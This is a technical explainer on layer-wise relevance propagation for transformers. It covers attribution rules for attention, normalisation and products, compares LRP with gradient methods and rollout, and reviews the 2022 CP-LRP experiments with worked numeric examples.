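# Layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers and large language models

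## Relevance propagation, gradients and the transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It works backward through the layers, dividing the output value among the parts of the input until every pixel or word has a signed share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, including a pre-trained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, appeared two years later. It contains operations that the 2015 rules do not cover well, and most later work on LRP for language models is an attempt to fill that gap.

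### The question an attribution answers

Given "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 continues with "Arctic". *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) uses this prompt to examine the model's internals. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, the output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input token contributed to one such output, here the logit of "Arctic".

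As an invented example, suppose the logit is 12 and LRP assigns 6 to "ice", 5 to "bear", 2 to "lives", −1 to "in" and 0 to the other tokens. The scores add up to 12, and the negative score marks a token that lowered the logit. The fact that an attribution looks sensible to a reader is not evidence of its faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what the output depends on.

A token's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary, so choosing its logit as the target keeps those tokens out of the explanation. To explain why a model scored one token higher than another, the target can instead be the difference between their logits. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this target to compare singular and plural verb forms.

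### Inside a transformer block

The model first maps each token to its embedding, a vector of learned numbers. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, each vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 blocks in turn. Each block consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

Write $X$ for the matrix with one row per token. Attention starts with three linear maps of it, the queries, keys and values:

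$$Q = XW_Q,\qquad K = XW_K,\qquad V = XW_V .$$

The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the key length $d_k$, is the attention score. A softmax over each row turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights then average the value vectors:

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{S_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{jk}}},\qquad O = AV .$$

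The weights in each row of $A$ are positive and sum to one. In the example, the model makes its prediction from the last position, the second "the", so information about the bear has to reach that position through attention. A large weight $A_{ji}$ on "bear" means that the value vector of "bear" makes up much of row $j$ of $O$. Real blocks run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine their results with another linear layer. Models that generate text from left to right also block attention to later tokens.

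The block does not replace a token's vector with the attention output. It adds the output to the vector that came in, which is the residual connection. Around these steps sits a normalisation that keeps the vectors at a steady scale. The common versions are LayerNorm and the simpler RMSNorm,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta}}\,g_j + h_j,\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2 + \delta}}\,g_j ,$$

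with learned constants $g_j$ and $h_j$ and a tiny $\delta$ against division by zero. GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise before attention and before the MLP, BERT-type models afterwards.

The MLP comes last. In its plain form, it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as GELU that acts on each number separately. A second residual connection adds the result back. After the final block, the logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of the last position's vector with a learned output vector for $w$.

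### Relevance propagation as of 2015

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a constraint. Relevance at the output equals the quantity to explain, and its sum stays the same in every layer down to the input:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} .$$

This is conservation, and on its own it does little to determine how relevance should be distributed. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) points out that a rule could give every pixel an equal share, or give the first pixel everything, and still preserve the total. Bach and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a rule divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. Every input then gets the sign of the prediction, including inputs that counted against it.

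So the method needs a rule for dividing relevance, and the rule should follow the forward computation. In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and the unit adds these contributions and a bias: $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of unit $j$ in proportion to the contributions, and each input then collects what it receives from all the units it feeds:

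$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction finite when $z_j$ is close to zero. (A variant much used in vision models, the gamma rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions to reduce noise.)

For an element-wise activation such as GELU, the identity rule applies, so the single input receives all the relevance of the single output, $R_i = R_j$. Bach and colleagues justify ignoring the nonlinearity for tanh and ReLU ($\max(0, z)$). Both functions are monotonically increasing and return zero at zero, so the contributions before the activation remain a sensible measure of how much each input contributed. GELU also returns zero at zero, but it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is not monotonic.

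Biases prevent exact conservation. If a unit's inputs contribute 3 and 1 and its bias is 2, then $z_j = 6$. If its relevance $R_j$ is also 6, the inputs receive 3 and 1, and the remaining 2 is assigned to the bias. With a bias of −2 instead, $z_j$ and $R_j$ are both 2, but the inputs still receive 3 and 1, which is twice the unit's relevance. In general, the inputs of unit $j$ receive a total of $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$ when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Achtibat and colleagues treat the bias as another input with a constant activation of one, so relevance is conserved when the bias's share is included. That share is still not passed on to the tokens, and Arras and colleagues note that token scores sum exactly to the logit only after all the model's biases are set to zero.

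Negative contributions have a more visible effect. A residual connection is just a sum, so the epsilon rule applies to it directly. Say that one entry of a token's vector is 5, the attention output adds −4, and the result, 1, has relevance 1. With $\varepsilon$ near zero the shares are

$$\frac{5}{1}\cdot 1 = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-4}{1}\cdot 1 = -4 .$$

The shares add up to 1, as conservation requires, but each is several times the total in magnitude. They grow as the contributions cancel more closely. For example, 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, and if that sum has relevance 1, the shares are 50 and −49. A stabiliser of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ halves them to 25 and −24.5, but half of the relevance disappears. A heatmap full of strong red and blue may therefore come from a small net effect.

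Splitting sums by absolute value, as *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) suggests for additions, would avoid this. The shares of the first sum then become 5/9 and 4/9. They stay small, but both are positive, so they no longer show that the second term reduced the sum. Bach and colleagues warned of this defect in 2015. The signed shares are awkward to read but closer to what the network computed.

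### Deriving rules by linearisation

Montavon and colleagues describe the original choice among propagation rules as mainly heuristic. Their Deep Taylor Decomposition has since become the usual way to derive a rule for a new kind of layer.

The starting point is a first-order Taylor expansion of the whole network around a root point $\tilde x$, an input similar to $x$ for which the output is zero. The relevance of input $p$ is then its term in the expansion:

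$$R_p = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_p - \tilde x_p).$$

For an image of a building, a good root point would be the same image with the building blurred out. Finding such a point in a deep network is hard because the search is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues add that the search can end at an image that looks the same as the original, in which case the difference between the two explains nothing. Deep Taylor Decomposition replaces the single expansion of the whole network with an easy one for each neuron, and chains the results from output to input.

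Achtibat and colleagues put the recipe in a general form. Approximate the output $f_j$ of a layer by a linear function,

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j ,$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at the reference point, and $\tilde b_j$ collects the constant part and the approximation error. Then treat the result as a linear layer:

$$R_i = \sum_j J_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(f_j(x))} .$$

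In a linear layer, the derivative equals the weight at every point, which gives the epsilon rule. Each output of an element-wise activation depends on only one input, so the identity rule passes all of that output's relevance to that input.

For other layers, the recipe does not specify where to put the reference point or what to do with $\tilde b_j$. One can let it absorb relevance like an ordinary bias, spread its share evenly over the inputs, or drop it. Different choices give different rules for the same layer, so deriving a rule in this framework does not show that it is the only reasonable one. Critics have also questioned the framework itself.

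### The gradient-based alternatives

LRP competes with methods that use the derivative of the output directly. Gradient×Input multiplies each input by that derivative:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a token, one sums this over all entries of its embedding. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$, often all zeros, to the actual input:

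$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Its scores sum to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$, a property known as completeness. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over $n$ noisy copies of the input,

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \xi_k),\qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

and some users multiply the result by the input as well. Gradient×Input costs one forward and one backward pass, like LRP. The other two need a backward pass for every sampled point, and they bring settings (the baseline, the noise level) that a user has no obvious way to tune when the right explanation is unknown. Arras and colleagues left both out of their comparison partly for that reason.

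The methods can disagree even on a network as simple as $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so Gradient×Input gives zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad also gives about zero, unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives 1. LRP with the epsilon rule gives zero because the ReLU is off, so the whole output comes from the constant 1 and all the relevance goes to that bias.

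That LRP and Gradient×Input agree here is no accident. Ignore $\varepsilon$, and suppose that the relevance of each unit in some layer already equals its value times the derivative of the output, $R_j = z_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$. Put this into the epsilon rule and $z_j$ cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

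The two methods are therefore the same through linear layers and can differ only at the activations. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP with the epsilon rule is Gradient×Input with the slope $g'(z)$ of each activation $g$ replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$, so the epsilon rule reduces to Gradient×Input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The two methods differ with GELU. At $z = 1$, for example, the ratio is about 0.84 and the slope about 1.08, and such differences multiply over the layers.

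The derivation also shows when dividing by $z_j$ causes problems. As long as relevance is proportional to activation, a small $z_j$ comes with a small $R_j$ and the quotient stays finite. But the quotient can become very large when a rule assigns relevance to a unit whose value is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found this problem with the sigmoid and softplus activations, which are not zero at zero, so the ratio $g(z)/z$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. With these activations, the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful attributions. Their proof also excludes units that multiply two signals, which are present in every transformer block.

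### Three operations without a good standard rule

Bach and colleagues say their rules directly fit layers in which each output is a function of a sum with one term per input. Linear layers, activations and residual connections qualify, but three parts of the transformer block do not.

Softmax computes each attention weight from all the scores in its row, and the weights do not go to zero when the scores do. For example, three scores of zero give three weights of one third. A rule cannot then divide relevance in proportion to the scores' contributions, because those are all zero. The identity rule would pass each weight's relevance to its own score, but the next step backward would then divide by that score, which is zero. Adding 10 to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, but it also changes the result of any rule that multiplies by the scores.

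**Products of two activations.** Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and some newer MLPs also multiply two signals. The epsilon rule is designed for products in which one factor is a fixed weight. Applying it twice, with each factor treated as fixed in turn, gives both factors the full relevance. For $2 \times 3 = 6$ with relevance 6, each factor gets 6, so the total doubles to 12. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the same doubling occurs for the whole matrix product $AV$. Gradient×Input has the same problem, since $a\cdot\partial(ab)/\partial a$ and $b\cdot\partial(ab)/\partial b$ both equal $ab$. Conservation requires the two shares to sum to 6, which allows a split of 3 and 3 but also one of 6 and 0.

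**Normalisation.** Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version practically unchanged, so the output has almost no slope in the direction of the input, and the input terms of a linear approximation at $x$ cancel. For the vector (3, 4), the first output of RMSNorm (with $g_1 = 1$) is 0.85. The two inputs receive +0.54 and −0.54, which sum to zero, so the bias term absorbs the whole 0.85. Achtibat and colleagues, citing a 2022 result of Ameen Ali and colleagues, report that the bias term absorbs 99 per cent of the relevance in LayerNorm with the usual settings. Gradient×Input scores taken just before a model's final normalisation also sum to about zero, whatever the logit. Placing the reference point at zero instead of at $x$, and counting the constant term as part of the input, passes all the relevance on.

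## Early adaptations and the value-only rule

The easiest way to explain a transformer is to draw its attention weights as a heatmap, since the model already computes them and they are expressed as shares of a whole. The weaknesses of these heatmaps led first to attention rollout and then, together with ideas from LRP, to the first propagation rules for transformers.

### Attention maps and attention rollout

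A large attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution, because the size of the value vector matters too. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. The weights also do not depend on which output one wants to explain, so the attention map for the ice-bear prompt is the same for "Arctic" and "desert". Above the first layer, position $i$ no longer represents only token $i$, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other tokens.

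Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured the effect of this mixing in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, from inputs such as "the key to the cabinets". They then replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. In layer 1, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the attention weights of the token that feeds the classifier. The correlation was −0.11 in layer 3 and 0.29 in layer 6.

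Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input tokens. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across the $L$ layers:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I,\qquad A_{\text{rollout}} = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)} .$$

The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a later position and adds the results, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains.

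For example, take two tokens and two layers. In layer 2, position 1 attends to the two positions with weights 0.2 and 0.8. In layer 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for position 1, and 0.8 and 0.2 for position 2. Averaging with the identity turns these rows into (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The first token's rollout score at position 1 is then

$$0.6\cdot 0.8 + 0.4\cdot 0.4 = 0.64,$$

and the second token gets 0.36. The top layer on its own pointed to the second token, but position 2 had by then taken in a good deal of the first.

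In the verb experiment, rollout raised the layer-6 correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was much smaller on DistilBERT, a small pre-trained BERT-type model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. There, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients instead and found correlations of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow to each token. It correlated about as well as rollout in the top layer but takes far more computation.

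Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and the choice of output, and it gives the residual connection a weight of one half regardless of what the model does. It also has no negative scores. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the model correctly predicts a singular verb after "the article on NNP large systems", and rollout gives high scores to both "article" and "systems" without showing whether "systems" supported the singular or counted against it. In models that block attention to later tokens, rollout also gives more weight to the start of the text unless the scores are corrected for how many tokens each position can see.

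### LRP in translation models

LRP can in principle supply the sign and the dependence on the output. Ding, Liu and colleagues brought it to machine translation in 2017, using an attention-based model that was not yet a transformer. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, carried their rules over to transformers that translate from English into Russian, German and French. The rule for weighted sums is the epsilon rule without its stabiliser, and relevance passes through activation functions unchanged. For an element-wise product $v = \prod_{u'} u'$, each factor $u$ receives a share in proportion to its size:

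$$R_u = \frac{u}{\sum_{u'} u'}\,R_v .$$

If relevance is split in proportion to the factors' values, then for $2\times 3 = 6$ with relevance 6, the factors get 2.4 and 3.6. These add up to 6, but the reason for the uneven split is unclear, since doubling either factor doubles the product. Factors with opposite signs cause worse problems. For $3\times(-2) = -6$ with relevance −6, the factors sum to 1 and receive −18 and +12. For $2\times(-2)$, the split is undefined because the factors sum to zero.

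The appendix that sets out these rules gives no separate rule for softmax or layer normalisation, and does not specify how to treat the product $AV$, where both matrices are activations. Achtibat and colleagues infer that Ding and colleagues used the identity rule for softmax and applied the epsilon rule to both factors of $AV$, which doubles the total relevance.

Voita and colleagues could tolerate such errors because they wanted to rank attention heads, not score tokens. They start from the logit of the most likely next token and propagate relevance back only as far as one encoder layer. They then sum the relevance of each head's outputs, divide by the total over all heads in the layer, and average over the generated tokens. The division removes any error that all heads in the layer share, such as a doubling closer to the output, but not errors that differ from head to head. In each layer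 a few heads had far more relevance than the rest, and pruning experiments broadly agreed with the ranking.

In a 2021 paper, Voita, Sennrich and Titov used LRP to compare how much a translation draws on the source sentence and on the words already produced. According to Achtibat and colleagues, their method linearises softmax and LayerNorm at the actual input and spreads the bias term evenly over the inputs. For $AV$, it uses a rule that counts only positive contributions. This rule is again applied to both factors, so the total relevance doubles there too. Arras and colleagues object that the method conserves relevance in the attention layer only because a later step rescales the scores. Because of this rescaling, the total can't be used to check the rules.

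Rescaling also does nothing about numerical instability. Suppose that an attention score is zero because two terms of the query-key product, 1.5 and −1.5, cancel. Its attention weight is still positive and can receive relevance, say 0.5. The identity rule hands the 0.5 to the score, and the epsilon rule then divides by that score. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the two terms get

$$\frac{1.5}{10^{-6}}\cdot 0.5 = 750{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-1.5}{10^{-6}}\cdot 0.5 = -750{,}000 .$$

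Spreading the softmax's bias term evenly has the same result, because a score of zero still receives an equal share. LayerNorm also has this problem. In the vector (3, 4, 0), the last entry gets a third of the bias term's relevance even though it is zero, and the bias term holds almost all the relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues tried both treatments of the softmax on LLaMA 2-7b, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. They gave it an encyclopedia passage about Mount Everest, asked how high the 1922 expedition had climbed, and explained its prediction of the first digit after "8,". With the attention weights held constant, the token scores lay between −4 and 4. With the identity rule or an evenly spread bias, they ranged up to about $10^{15}$ in both directions and looked like random noise. The softmax rule caused the instability, since it was the only difference between the unstable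 runs and a stable one. But LLaMA 2-7b is far larger than the translation models of 2017 to 2021, and the experiment does not show that the published results for those models were noise.

### Relevance inside a rollout

Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined the two lines of work in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). Their method uses LRP to assign a relevance score to every attention weight in every head, then multiplies each score by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and combines the layers as rollout does. Because the gradient depends on the chosen output, the relevance map for "cat" can differ from the map for "dog" in the same picture.

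The LRP part of Chefer and colleagues' method still has some of the problems described earlier. Achtibat and colleagues describe it as using the identity rule for softmax and normalisation, and the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ for both factors of a matrix product. Chefer and colleagues prove that applying the epsilon rule to both factors doubles the relevance, and they correct for this by rescaling the two factors' relevance according to the absolute size of their totals. For $2\times 3 = 6$, this changes the shares from 6 and 6 to 3 and 3. The correction conserves relevance across the product but leaves the identity rule at the softmax, which causes the instability.

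The final scores come from multiplying relevance by a gradient and discarding the negative part, so they do not add up to the output and are not relevance in the LRP sense. Achtibat and colleagues describe them as an approximation of a mean squared relevance.

A second paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), drops LRP altogether. In place of the relevance it uses the attention weight itself:

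$$\bar A = \mathrm{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big].$$

Here $\nabla A$ holds the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathrm{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The matrices $\bar A$ then go through a rollout. The simpler method was more faithful in cross-attention layers, where one sequence attends to another. This result counts against the LRP part of the first method, though the instability at the softmax may well explain it.

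Both versions discard evidence against the prediction. An attention weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2 counts as zero, just like a weight with no effect. Neither version scores units outside the attention maps, such as MLP neurons.

### Where Gradient×Input breaks conservation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, went back to conservation as the guiding requirement. They take Gradient×Input as the default and check, one layer at a time, where the total changes. For a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, the chain rule turns Gradient×Input into a propagation rule:

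$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a transformer, LayerNorm and attention do not conserve relevance under this rule.

**LayerNorm.** Leave out the learned constants and write $\tilde x_j = x_j - \mathrm{E}[x]$ for the centred input. Multiplying the whole input by a number $c$ changes the output to

$$y_j(c) = \frac{c\,\tilde x_j}{\sqrt{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta}} .$$

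The derivative of this with respect to $c$, taken at $c = 1$, is the sum of every input times its partial derivative:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = y_j\,\frac{\delta}{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta} .$$

Since $\delta$ is tiny, the contributions to $y_j$ sum to almost nothing, as with the vector (3, 4) in the previous section. Summing over the outputs gives the result that Ali and colleagues prove:

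$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\delta}{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta}\,\sum_j R(y_j).$$

With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, one millionth of the relevance remains, so the 99 per cent loss that Achtibat and colleagues quote is too low. In a language model, LayerNorm normalises each token's vector separately, so this loss occurs for every token. The entries of the vector can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel. Residual connections bypass every normalisation except the last in GPT-2 and the Llama models, whereas every path from input to output in BERT-type models passes through all of them.

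The output $O$ of an attention head depends on the tokens through both the values and the attention weights. Because $O$ is a weighted sum of the values, the values alone account for all of it. Any relevance that Gradient×Input passes through the attention scores is therefore extra, and it is counted twice because each score is a product of a query and a key, and relevance passes once through each.

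Take one output position and two tokens with scores 0 and 1.10, which give attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and let the values be the single numbers 2 and 6. The output is

$$0.25\cdot 2 + 0.75\cdot 6 = 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 .$$

The derivative of the output with respect to the second score is $0.75\cdot(6 - 5) = 0.75$. Multiplied by the score, this gives about 0.82. The score of zero adds nothing. Gradient×Input assigns 0.82 to the keys and another 0.82 to the query, so an output of 5 gets a total relevance of 6.65. In general,

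$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between the scores $q$ and the vectors $x$ that the head averages, under the attention weights of position $j$. Ali and colleagues state the formula for centred scores and inputs, but both extra terms in their proof are covariances even without that assumption. The covariance can have either sign. If the token with the higher score had the smaller value in the example, relevance would go missing instead. A head can therefore count for too much or too little in the explanation, depending on a quantity that has nothing to do with its share of the output.

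### The two rules of CP-LRP

The remedy is to treat the part that makes each layer nonlinear as a constant while computing the explanation. The layer is then linear, so the epsilon rule (with $\varepsilon = 0$) applies. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

In attention, the weights $A$ are held at the values they took in the forward pass. Each value entry then receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the head's output:

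$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{\sum_{i'} A_{ji'}V_{i'p}}\,R(O_{jp}) .$$

In the example with values 2 and 6, the shares are 0.5 and 4.5, which sum to 5. Queries and keys get zero. The idea comes from work on recurrent networks, where a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. Arras and colleagues call it the signal-take-all rule. In transformers, the attention weight acts as the gate.

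In LayerNorm, the constant is the denominator, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta}$. Only the subtraction of the mean remains to be explained, and that is a linear map with the matrix $C = I - \frac1N \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,C_{i'j}}\,R(y_j).$$

The denominator of LayerNorm cancels out of the fraction. Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens, but the usual LayerNorm takes the mean over the entries of one token's vector, so $N$ should be the length of that vector. RMSNorm does not subtract a mean, so the rule reduces to the identity rule, which gives each input exactly the relevance of its own output. For the vector (3, 4) from the previous section, the first output is 0.85, and all its relevance goes to the 3.

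Both rules need very little code, since stopping the gradient at the two constants and running Gradient×Input gives the same scores.

The normalisation rule ignores the effect each entry has on the other outputs through the denominator. Raising the 4 in (3, 4) increases the denominator and so lowers the first output, but the 4 gets no negative relevance for this. If a model used a large entry to suppress the others, the relevance scores would not show it. However, the available alternative was a rule that loses almost all of the total relevance.

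### The normalisation rule as an expansion at zero

For Ali and colleagues, holding the denominator constant was a device to restore conservation. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from Deep Taylor Decomposition. They write the normalisation as $f_j(x) = x_j/g(x)$, where $g$ is the denominator, and place the reference point at zero instead of at $x$. The partial derivatives are

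$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{g(x)}\,[i = j] \;-\; \frac{x_j}{g(x)^2}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i},$$

where $[i=j]$ is 1 if the indices agree and 0 otherwise. At zero, $x_j = 0$ removes the second term, and $g(0) = \sqrt\delta$. (The paper prints $\delta$ without the root.) So each output depends only on its own input:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt\delta} + \tilde b_i .$$

Each output has only one input, so that input receives all of the output's relevance. This gives the identity rule, whether one drops the bias term or counts it as part of the input. In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean is a separate linear step that uses the epsilon rule, as before.

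This justification is weaker than it looks. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the linear term for the first entry of (3, 4) is 3,000, while the true output is 0.85, so the bias term must be about −2,999. The expansion is therefore useless as an approximation of the layer at the actual input, and the rule follows only because the cross terms vanish at zero. Placing the reference point at $x$ in the same framework gives the collapse instead. The rule has a better practical justification because it conserves relevance, is stable since a zero input gives a zero output, and did well in tests.

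### Queries and keys without relevance

The attention rule has a greater drawback. An attention head first computes how much weight to give each token and then combines information from the tokens using those weights, but CP-LRP explains only the second step. Its scores show which tokens the head drew information from, but not why those tokens received attention.

Suppose a prompt lists "Anna 4, Ben 7" and then asks for Ben's number. From the last position, a single attention head matches the name in the question with the name in the list and copies the 7. The value-only rule gives the relevance to "7". Neither "Ben" gets any for its part in the lookup, because the one in the question acted through the query and the one in the list acted through the key. Yet changing the name in the question to Anna would change the answer to 4. A real model would spread the lookup over several heads and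 layers, and "Ben" would probably get some relevance through its own value vectors and the residual connection, but that amount would not measure its role in directing attention.

For the same reason, CP-LRP gives every neuron in the query and key layers a score of zero, so it cannot rank them. Achtibat and colleagues consider this a main drawback and say it also makes the token scores less faithful.

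The value-only rule still has advantages. It conserves relevance without rescaling, and it avoids the softmax, where every earlier attempt had run into trouble. It also addresses a narrower but well-defined question, which is what tokens supplied the content of the output, given where the model attended. That may be nearly all there is to explain in a sentiment classifier that mostly collects words such as "best" and "awful", but an explanation of a lookup also has to cover how the model chose where to attend.

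### The tests of 2022

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation by plotting the sum of the input scores against the model's output. The two were nearly equal with CP-LRP but not with Gradient×Input. For one model, a handwritten-digit classifier, the Gradient×Input sum tended to fall as the output rose.

The 2022 paper attributes the remaining small deviations to biases in the linear layers. Activation functions are a likely second source, because the 2022 implementation applied its new rules only to attention and normalisation and used the plain gradient for everything else. For a GELU with input 1, the gradient passes on about 1.29 times (1.08/0.84) the relevance it receives. Arras and colleagues credit Eberle and colleagues (2023) with the first LRP implementation for a complete transformer, and use the identity rule for activations in their own version. The method that later papers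 test under the same name therefore differs slightly from the 2022 method.

The main experiments used seven text datasets (film reviews, tweets and dialogue) and two graph datasets (digits cut into patches, and molecules). The text models were BERT-type classifiers. The activation test starts with every token replaced by an unknown-word marker, then restores the original tokens one by one, most relevant first. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The pruning test instead starts with the original input and replaces tokens in order of absolute relevance, smallest first. It measures how far the logits move, so lower is better.

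The baselines were random scores, last-layer attention, rollout, attention flow, the second method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, and Gradient×Input. These are the results on the two film-review datasets, without attention flow, which was too expensive to run on IMDB:

| Method | SST-2 activation ↑ | SST-2 pruning ↓ | IMDB activation ↑ | IMDB pruning ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 | 2.16 |
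| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 2.56 | 0.708 | 1.65 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.738 | 1.04 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.872 | 1.63 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

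CP-LRP had the best score on all nine datasets in both tests. It was also slightly faster than Gradient×Input, taking 0.012 seconds per SST-2 sentence compared with 0.017, because stopping the gradient reduces computation.

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. On its own, it beat Gradient×Input on every dataset in both tests. The attention rule on its own made the activation score worse on IMDB and on the molecules, and the pruning score worse on three datasets. Adding it to the normalisation rule helped on every dataset, but usually only slightly. On SST-2, for example, the activation score rose from 0.907 to 0.908. The results are good evidence for holding the denominator constant, but much weaker evidence for withholding relevance from queries and keys. The variant with only the normalisation rule sends relevance to queries and keys through the plain gradient, and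 its activation scores are close to those of CP-LRP. But it does not conserve relevance in attention, and the experiments included no method that gave queries and keys a share while conserving the total.

The comparison is also limited because its tables give no error bars and its baselines include neither Integrated Gradients nor Chefer, Gur and Wolf's first method, which uses LRP. All the text tasks involve classifying sentiment, emotion or hate speech. Single words carry much of the evidence in these tasks, so ignoring queries and keys probably does little harm.

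Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a public DistilBERT model for film reviews. They applied it to the difference between the positive and negative logits and collected the relevance of personal names. Male and female names had similar distributions. But "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed most strongly towards a positive classification, and "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those that pushed towards a negative one. They count it as an advantage that they did not have to generate altered sentences, but this also means they did not test whether swapping the names changed the classifications as the relevance scores would suggest.

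## Propagating relevance through the attention weights

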